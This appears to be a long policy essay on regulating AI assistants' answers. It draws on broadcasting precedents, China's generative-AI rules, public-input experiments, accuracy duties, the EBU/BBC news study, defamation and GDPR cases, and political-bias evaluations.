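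By the 1980s the FCC believed that the fairness doctrine discouraged broadcasters from covering controversial issues. A station that aired an attack on vaccines had to find time for a reply, but it could avoid the subject with little risk because the FCC rarely enforced the duty to cover important issues. In August 1987 the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine, citing growth in the number of stations and evidence that broadcasters were avoiding controversy. Congress had passed a bill earlier that year to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it.

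Britain still has rules of this kind. The Communications Act 2003 requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy and due impartiality. In other programmes, they must also treat political and industrial controversies and current public policy with due impartiality. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, and Ofcom also considers what the audience is likely to expect. Broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time, and outside the news they can achieve balance over a series of linked programmes. In 2019 Ofcom fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 for seven breaches of the impartiality rules.

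In April 2022 Mark Steyn, a GB News presenter, told viewers that official figures proved that a third dose of a Covid vaccine led to more infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The agency that published the figures had warned against using them this way, because people who had the third dose differed from those who had not, for example in age and health. Ofcom found in March 2023 that the programme had materially misled its audience. Steyn challenged the decision in the High Court and lost. Ofcom relied on its rule against misleading factual programmes, not on its impartiality rules, and did not suggest that GB News had to keep criticism of vaccines off the air.

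The British approach would split the mother's request into a question of policy and a question of fact. A broadcaster would have to reflect more than one view on whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, but giving both sides equal time on whether the vaccine causes autism would mislead the audience. This distinction is more useful for an assistant than the plain requirement to present opposing views, though someone has to decide which questions of fact are settled.

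### Whether the old reasons still hold

Assistants are not scarce in the way broadcast frequencies are. Anyone with enough money can train a model, and a good home computer can run one of the free ones. The nearest equivalent to scarcity is concentration, because a few companies' products dominate the market. Concentration may justify regulation, but a government could also respond by making it easier to switch assistants. The US Supreme Court has declined to treat concentration like scarcity. In 1974, five years after *Red Lion*, it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, although many American cities by then had only one paper.

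The broadcasting licence has no close equivalent for AI assistants either. Broadcasters accepted duties in exchange for free use of a public resource, but AI companies in the United States and Britain have made no such bargain over what their assistants say. The European Union's Digital Services Act rests instead on the size of a service's audience, which is how it came to cover ChatGPT.

The size of a broadcaster's audience mattered partly because everyone heard the same programme. An assistant may reach more people than any radio station, but each of them has a private conversation. Fred Cook could demand airtime to reply because other people had heard the attack on him. If an assistant told a thousand users that Cook was a liar, he might never find out. Regulators could not rely on complaints from the public, as Ofcom largely does, and would need to see conversation logs or run many tests.

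Private conversations also undermine the British idea of balance across a series. A broadcaster can air one view on Monday and another on Thursday because the same people may watch both, but a user doesn't see what an assistant tells other people. Suppose an assistant tells parents who distrust vaccines that they are right to worry, and tells parents who favor vaccines that the critics are fools. Its answers would be balanced overall, yet no parent would have their own view challenged. Any test of balance for assistants would therefore have to compare how the same version treats different kinds of users, as well as average its answers.

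One reason for regulation has arguably become stronger. An assistant's conversations all come from the same model and system prompt, so a single unannounced change can slant millions of them on the same day. Users would find that harder to notice than a slant in a newspaper, where readers can see the front page.

Broadcasting also reached people who had not asked for it, which helped to justify stricter rules than those for books. A user who asks for one side of an argument has chosen to hear it, so the case for forcing the other side on her is weaker. But she may expect an assistant to be neutral, which she would not expect of a campaigner's pamphlet. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes surveys in which 47% of respondents said that talking to chatbots made them feel more certain about their beliefs. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but the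 figure is high enough to interest a regulator in the effect.

The broadcasting precedents support a duty not to mislead, which matters in any medium, much more strongly than a duty to present opposing views in every answer. The duty to present opposing views depended on shared audiences and, in America, on scarce frequencies.

### China's answer: the state decides

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures took effect that August. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits discrimination and requires companies to take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. An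 April draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.

The company is legally responsible for the content as its producer. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating that content, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. Regulators can ask the company where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

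A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. A technical document from February 2024 sets out the tests, and it became the basis for a national standard that came into force in November 2025. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Staff draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the assistant's answers must be acceptable. The assistant must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another sample, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its assistant avoid politics altogether.

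Officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the CAC was testing models from large companies and start-ups with batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. By the end of that year, 302 services had completed the filing process.

Chinese regulators have since added or proposed rules similar to some in California. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for assistants that imitate human personalities, which would require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and bar them from manipulating users' emotions.

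The Chinese system includes several things that Western proposals often lack, such as a list of risks, numerical thresholds, a test before release and a regulator who can keep a product off the market. It also limits unnecessary refusals. Its weakness is how the state defines harm. In 2018 Chinese regulators found that the company Changchun Changsheng had sold more than 250,000 substandard doses of a vaccine for infants. A Chinese mother who wanted the best case against vaccination would have good reason to ask about this. A frank answer would help her judge the risk, but an official of the same state that failed to supervise the vaccine maker might think the answer undermined social stability. A company that is unsure how the official will react has an incentive to make its assistant say less.

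### Letting the public write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public make part of the decision. They used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The developer then uses those choices to train the assistant. Anthropic's staff normally wrote or selected the principles, but this time 1,002 American adults proposed their own and voted on one another's through a website called Polis. The sample matched the US population by age, sex, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

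Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles could not achieve, such as making the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements. They then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, and kept the statements with the highest scores.

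This rule can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to a group in which 90% think an assistant should write one-sided leaflets on request, and the rest belong to a group in which 30% think so. Overall, 70% are in favour, so the statement would easily win a majority vote. But its score is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, far below the roughly 0.72 that a statement needed in the experiment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. That criticism is only partly fair, because a large group could not simply outvote the other one. But the method does not protect small minorities spread across both groups. For example, parents whose children cannot have vaccines for medical reasons would hardly affect either percentage.

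Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's own principles. The two sets shared roughly half their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But this model refused political questions more often. It would probably have given the mother a straight answer about autism and avoided the subject of mandates. The vaccination question is difficult because principles conflict, but Huang and colleagues did not ask the public how to resolve such conflicts and left that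 to the model.

Anthropic adopted very little of this. According to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) complains that the much longer constitution of January 2026 does not refer to the experiment and contains none of its lessons. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* lists "several Claude models" alongside Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), with thanks to Anthropic staff and external reviewers. One small American experiment on an older model cannot prove that democratic input works, although Abiri thinks the public's model did. His main objection, which does not depend on that claim, is that Anthropic decided whether to hold the vote, what to count and whether to use the result.

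### OpenAI's survey and newer attempts

OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people who could read English each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. They lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was weakest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which are subjects much like the mother's request.

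The 80% figure partly reflects the model that did the ranking, which OpenAI had previously trained on data about human preferences. That training could make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. Participants also judged each answer in isolation, so someone who preferred a more permissive answer did not have to think about what would happen if millions of people got it.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI adopted some, including new wording on political content. It turned down or postponed two others, on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The company's concern about mass political manipulation was reasonable, and a survey of individual answers could not have addressed it. But OpenAI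 did not ask the participants whether the final changes reflected what they meant.

Hitzig and colleagues studied why the same participants preferred particular answers. They published a full set of about 15,000 criteria, many of which contradict each other, and a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. The shorter set is easier to train on, but they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. People preferred the answer that scored better on these criteria only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a carefully written public standard may therefore be a poor guide to what any one person wants.

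In the newest experiment, AI agents debate on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), a study with 746 participants, found that people preferred having an agent represent them to giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part themselves. Agents might also let people influence rules that depend on confidential company information. But an agent had more influence if its owner told it to be wordier or less cooperative, so people who knew how to instruct their agents could get more than their share of influence.

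Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. One of their two online sessions was about how chatbots should offer guidance and advice, Democracy Technologies reports. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 forum in which several companies, including Microsoft, joined Meta to consult 503 people from India and the United States about what AI agents should be allowed to do for their users. Participants wanted final approval over riskier tasks. In both cases, the companies remained free to ignore the public's advice.

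### Who takes part, and who has the last word

The choice of participants can determine the result. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) distinguishes an assistant's users, people who answer surveys, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. Users know the product, but the vaccination question also affects children who have never used it. Paid participants can answer detailed questions, but Dai notes that academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, which probably affects who signs up. Defining the public by country can also be a mistake. The Americans in Anthropic's experiment did not represent Claude's users in India, and an assistant that followed each country's majority might treat vaccines as safe in one country and doubtful in another.

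The public does not seem to want companies to make these choices alone. In a survey of 51,993 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Yet 71% wanted the government to be involved. These results are compatible if people want the government to set limits on companies without writing the assistants' answers itself.

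Consulting the public is also much easier than giving it power. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on which decisions people can influence, at what stage, and how their input changes the outcome. By that measure, the company experiments give people very little control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the big AI companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them.

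In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her proposal concerns the speed of AI development, but a similar assembly could consider rules for assistants' answers. It could not rule on every request, so it would have to decide representative cases, such as the mother's leaflet, and give reasons that developers could apply to similar ones. A company might reasonably refuse to be bound by a rule that proved dangerous or impossible to follow. The company could instead promise to adopt the assembly's rules by default, publish its reasons whenever it departed from one, and let an outside body decide whether those reasons were good enough.

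## Accuracy as a public standard

An assistant should be accurate on any reading of the public interest, but accuracy can mean four different duties: to state no falsehoods, to avoid stating what the system itself treats as false, to show sources and uncertainty, and to correct reported errors. A company can meet one duty and breach another, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

### Four duties and a question about the Pope

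In late May 2025, journalists at public broadcasters asked AI assistants who the Pope was. Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one journalist that Francis was still Pope. The answers appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

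All three assistants breached the duty not to state falsehoods. An auditor can establish this by checking each answer and its date against a reliable record of who was Pope. She can do this without access to the company, but only if both sides accept the record, and for many questions no such record exists.

Copilot also gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer, so it may have breached the duty not to state what the system treats as false, or it may have failed to connect the two facts. Outsiders rarely have even this much evidence. An auditor would normally have to search the model's internals for signs that it represents a statement as false while asserting it, and researchers disagree about what it means for a model to believe something.

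ChatGPT linked part of its answer to Wikipedia's article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, but the article did not support what ChatGPT had written about Francis. An auditor can check sources by opening the links. To check uncertainty, she needs a large set of answers to see whether about 80% of the claims that an assistant calls 80% likely turn out to be true. An assistant could meet this duty and still be wrong often, as long as it warned users when it was unsure.

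The company is responsible for correcting errors. To check that it has done so, the auditor would need a dated complaint, the company's record of what it did, and repeated tests afterwards, because the assistant may give a single correct answer by chance.

### Proposals for a duty of truth

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made the first detailed case for holding AI systems to a standard of truth. They prefer requiring a system to say what is true over requiring it to say what it believes. If a company is held responsible only for statements its model disbelieves, its training may produce a model that sincerely believes convenient falsehoods.

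No system can be right every time, so Evans and colleagues propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. For an assistant that could search the web, naming the wrong Pope five weeks after Francis died was negligent, but the same error in the first few minutes might not have been. The standard would rise as systems improved. It would also apply even without proof of harm, since tracing harm is expensive and people may never learn that an assistant misled them.

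Evans and colleagues suggest two kinds of institution, which either industry or government could set up. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. They would accept stricter rules for AI than for people, partly because monitoring a machine's statements is cheaper and partly because a machine's freedom to lie matters less than a person's.

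In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry about "careless speech", by which they mean confident, helpful-sounding answers that contain errors, misleading references or bias. They worry more about gradual damage to science, education and shared knowledge than about one disastrous answer. They found that European law imposes duties of truth only in limited areas, and they propose a legal duty of truth for companies that provide language models. Wachter told the University of Oxford (2024) that existing incentives favour reducing liability and maximising profit over making models more truthful. She and her co-authors want open, democratic processes to help decide what counts as truthful. These processes would meet the same difficulties as the public consultations that AI companies have tried.

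### Testing the argument for a duty

The case for a duty rests on three premises: people rely on what assistants tell them, one company's errors can reach millions, and the company can prevent those errors.

People increasingly rely on AI chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used them for news, up three percentage points in a year, and 16% of those under 35 did (Advanced Television, *Trust in news hits record low*, 2026). An Ofcom survey put the figure for Britain at one in five (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026). In BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

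The premise about scale is plausible, but outsiders would find it hard to check because only the company has the logs needed to count how many users received a false answer.

Companies can reduce errors, even those described as inevitable "hallucinations", because an assistant can decline to answer. The EBU and BBC found that assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. They cite OpenAI research that attributes hallucinations to how companies train and test models, which rewards guessing over admitting doubt.

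A small calculation shows how scoring produces this. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and loses *c* points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, guessing beats admitting ignorance when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With no penalty for errors, the model should always guess. If an error loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The company sets the penalty, and a higher one means users get "I don't know" more often. The company can therefore greatly reduce errors but not eliminate them, which supports a duty to take care rather than a duty never to be wrong.

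### The broadcasters' study

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, ran the largest test of assistants' answers about news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from real searches and did not try to trick the assistants. In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They also graded 353 answers to questions of local interest.

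The journalists assessed each answer's accuracy, including its quotations, as well as its sourcing, its context and whether it separated opinion from fact. They also checked whether the assistant had added opinions and attributed them to the broadcaster. They rated the answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

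They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The rows on facts and context, and some of the figures for quotations, are calculated from the published counts.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 678 | 675 | 675 | 681 |
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
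| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations, where the answer had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score because of its sourcing, but it made the fewest significant factual errors. Some errors came from old sources, as when Copilot relied on a 2006 article to tell a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Others came from misreading good sources. Gemini claimed that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

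The BBC had run a smaller test on its own in December 2024. Comparing only its own results, it found that the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the second test used free versions and the first had used some paid ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second.

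Companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate assistants are in December 2026. The broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability.

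### Journalists as judges, and the result as a legal limit

The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies, which could not choose the questions or stop publication. But the broadcasters have a stake in the results. Assistants compete with them for audiences, and a high error rate supports their report's requests for more control over how AI companies use their journalism and for regulators to consider making public broadcasters' content more prominent.

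The journalists graded the answers without seeing the assistants' names, so they could not mark down a company they disliked, and colleagues checked the evidence for every significant issue. But the journalists knew that every answer came from an AI. The test included no summaries written by people, so it cannot show how many faults the same journalists would have found in human work. The published method also does not mention two journalists grading the same answer separately, which would have shown how much the results depended on the grader.

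Journalists are still well placed to judge whether an assistant has misquoted their own reports. A regulator could keep them as graders and reduce the conflict of interest by mixing in human-written answers and sending a random sample to graders outside the news industry. Companies' own figures are no substitute, because companies have an even more direct interest in the result. Perplexity, for example, claims 93.9% accuracy for one of its modes, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

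The 45% figure would make a poor legal limit. A 40% limit on answers with significant issues would have failed only Gemini, while a 15% limit on answers with significant factual errors would have failed the other three assistants and passed Gemini. The choice of questions matters just as much. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

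The broadcasters also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. An average gives a wrong date in a football story the same weight as a wrong account of the law, although the second could get a user into trouble. A regulator could still use such a test by requiring companies to publish results for each language and major version, and by investigating when a new version did worse than the last.

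### What courts have done with false answers

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought one of the first libel cases over an AI assistant's answer. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the claim was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. It held that a reader in Riehl's position, who knew ChatGPT made things up and had seen its warnings, could not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had conceded he suffered no actual damage.

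Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Judge Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, since otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. She also relied on unchallenged expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticizes that test because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court then judges it.

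The plaintiff has done better so far in a Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual-assault accusations and a criminal record for him. Google does not contend that the statements are true. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements he is suing over, and Adams accepted that ignored warnings might help prove knowledge or recklessness.

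The court decided only that Starbuck's claims are possible, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. His figure of 2,843,917 users who received falsehoods about him came from the chatbot. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he called a habitual liar. The objection is fair, and Starbuck will need Google's records to overcome it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the evidence of damage that Walters lacked. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, contained a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026.

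Munich's regional court has gone furthest. Two publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews accused them of scams and linked them to companies they had no connection to. The source that Google listed first, a law firm's article, did not mention them. On 28 May 2026 the court held that the overviews were Google's own statements and ordered it not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 per breach (LG München I, 2026). Google says it will appeal, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026).

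Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could check it, and that an overview would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. It also found that Google could have compared the overview with the pages it drew on, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court was deciding whether to order Google to stop making the statements. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the ruling does not directly contradict the one in Georgia.

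The two courts disagree about what users can be expected to do, and the German view may win more support as assistants improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI more. In England, however, she expects many claimants to struggle because they must prove serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one user saw the answer and did not believe it.

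### Complaints under Europe's data-accuracy rule

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. An individual can complain to a regulator without proving damage, and the regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf (noyb, 2025). noyb wants OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to stop such errors. According to noyb's case page, Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead, and the case is still pending after about 20 months.

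OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with web search, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after that change, but the false association may remain in the model and resurface when ChatGPT answers without searching. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking a person's name stops the falsehood, but it also blocks true answers about that person and anyone who shares the name.

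Libel and data protection law protect those an assistant talks about, although the GDPR does not protect companies. Neither body of law does much for the assistant's users. Gemini told a BBC journalist that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, when the new law banned only their sale and supply. Perplexity told a Czech journalist that the law prohibited surrogacy, which Czech law does not regulate. Nobody would have had a libel claim over those answers, however many people received them. Wachter and colleagues' proposed duty would fill that gap.

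### The danger of an official judge of truth

A body with the power to punish false answers could also punish unwelcome ones. Even an honest body would sometimes be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, on the advice of health authorities. It stopped in May, as scientists and governments took the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. If a regulator had imposed that rule on every assistant, users would have found it harder to learn that the question was open. Other questions are not purely factual. The answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", one of the broadcasters' 30 questions, depends on what the user means by a dictator.

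Evans and colleagues warn that politicians could capture the adjudicators for propaganda or censorship, or that official opinion could simply become rigid. They therefore propose punishing only egregious untruths, letting assistants put forward unconventional theories, and keeping adjudicators from relying too heavily on earlier rulings. These limits would help, but a government intent on censorship could ignore them.

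A better reply is to regulate how carefully companies avoid and correct errors, instead of regulating content. A company would have to measure and publish its error rates, link claims to sources that support them, and investigate complaints by a deadline. The Munich court's comparison shows how much a regulator could check this way. The regulator would only have to decide whether the cited page said a publisher ran scams, not whether the publisher actually did. By contrast, Britain's due-accuracy rule for broadcast news sometimes requires Ofcom to judge the facts themselves.

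Checking an answer against its sources would not catch every error, because a source can be satirical, out of date or wrong. Gemini, for example, once answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news. A few subjects, such as the law in force, the date of an election or the maximum dose of a medicine, have an authoritative record that a regulator could reasonably require assistants to match. Outside those subjects, duties to show sources and correct errors are much safer to enforce than a general duty to be right.

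Even a duty to correct requires someone to decide whether there was an error. Suppose a minister demands that an assistant stop saying he took bribes, although newspapers have published good evidence that he did. A company that risks a fine for refusing, and nothing for giving in, will probably delete the claim. The law would therefore need to let the company keep a statement if the company has checked the evidence and given its reasons, and leave the minister to challenge those reasons in court.

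## Political even-handedness as a public standard

An assistant that never says anything false can still favour one side in politics, by arguing better for that side or refusing more of the other side's requests. People who want a public standard against this use "neutrality", "balance" and "fairness" interchangeably, but each can require a different answer to a question such as whether to raise the US federal minimum wage.

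A neutral assistant takes no side, while a balanced one gives the main arguments for and against in every answer. An auditor tests for symmetry by having one user ask for an essay in favour of the increase and another ask for an essay against it. A symmetrical assistant writes both equally well, although each essay is one-sided. An assistant that stayed close to average opinion would support the increase, because polls usually find that most Americans do.

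An assistant that refuses to discuss the minimum wage takes no side and treats both essay-writers alike, but it gives nobody a balanced account. Closeness to average opinion is the weakest of these standards. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and an assistant built to match that average would have advised interracial couples not to marry. Even-handedness, which means judging opposing political views by the same measure, is closest to symmetry. Symmetry is also the easiest of the four to test, though the result depends heavily on what the tester compares.

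### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moderate views are political too, so an assistant whose answers fall halfway between left and right is not neutral. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. Nobody could verify perfect neutrality either, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be certain what its developer intended. Models also learn from text and ratings that carry people's biases. Because their output is partly random, even a model that was neutral on average could give slanted answers.

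This is a good argument against a law that simply orders assistants to be neutral, since no company could comply, but not against asking for less slant. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Applies to | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users may lose information they need, such as what their rights are |
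| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering directly | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side but labels the answer as biased | The answer may still sway people |
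| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats similar requests alike, whoever makes them | Answers ignore users' circumstances |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Users hear only what they already believe |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users may be swayed even if they know about them |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Developers offer assistants with different slants | Users get contradictory answers, and some systems may spread misinformation |

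A developer cannot adopt all eight, because uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites. Reflective neutrality is also hard to distinguish from sycophancy. Diversity would work only if people knew each assistant's slant, so Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for AI systems, but they do not settle who would write it.

The researchers also decided how assistants should answer different kinds of question, then tested four models against those choices. They wanted straight answers to questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a ban on slavery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time, which suggests that an assistant can be too balanced. GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices overall, but it had also classified the answers, and a check by two people on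 a small sample found only 75% agreement.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure slant

OpenAI staff compiled about 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, an evaluation the company published in October 2025. Each topic has five versions, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. The versions on immigration include a complaint about "racist border militarization" and a claim that the country is being invaded.

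One of the models under test, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 being very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, also scored above zero. The models did worst on emotional questions, and angry liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

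Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI presents this as a test of objectivity without defining bias. The five faults do cover more than favouring one side. An assistant that cheered on angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score badly for amplifying users' views, even though it favoured neither. OpenAI has good reason to discourage that behaviour, but the total score does not measure how far ChatGPT favours one party.

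OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. Most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often its political answers are biased. If ChatGPT gave a billion answers a day, the estimate would still allow up to 100,000 a day with signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares an assistant's answers to opposing requests. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, jokes, stories and analysis. The prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score lower if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points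 for the other.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In a separate measure of balance, Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same.

In this comparison, Anthropic tested its own models with a system prompt that it had recently updated to encourage even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The score for GPT-5 may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT was for ordinary users.

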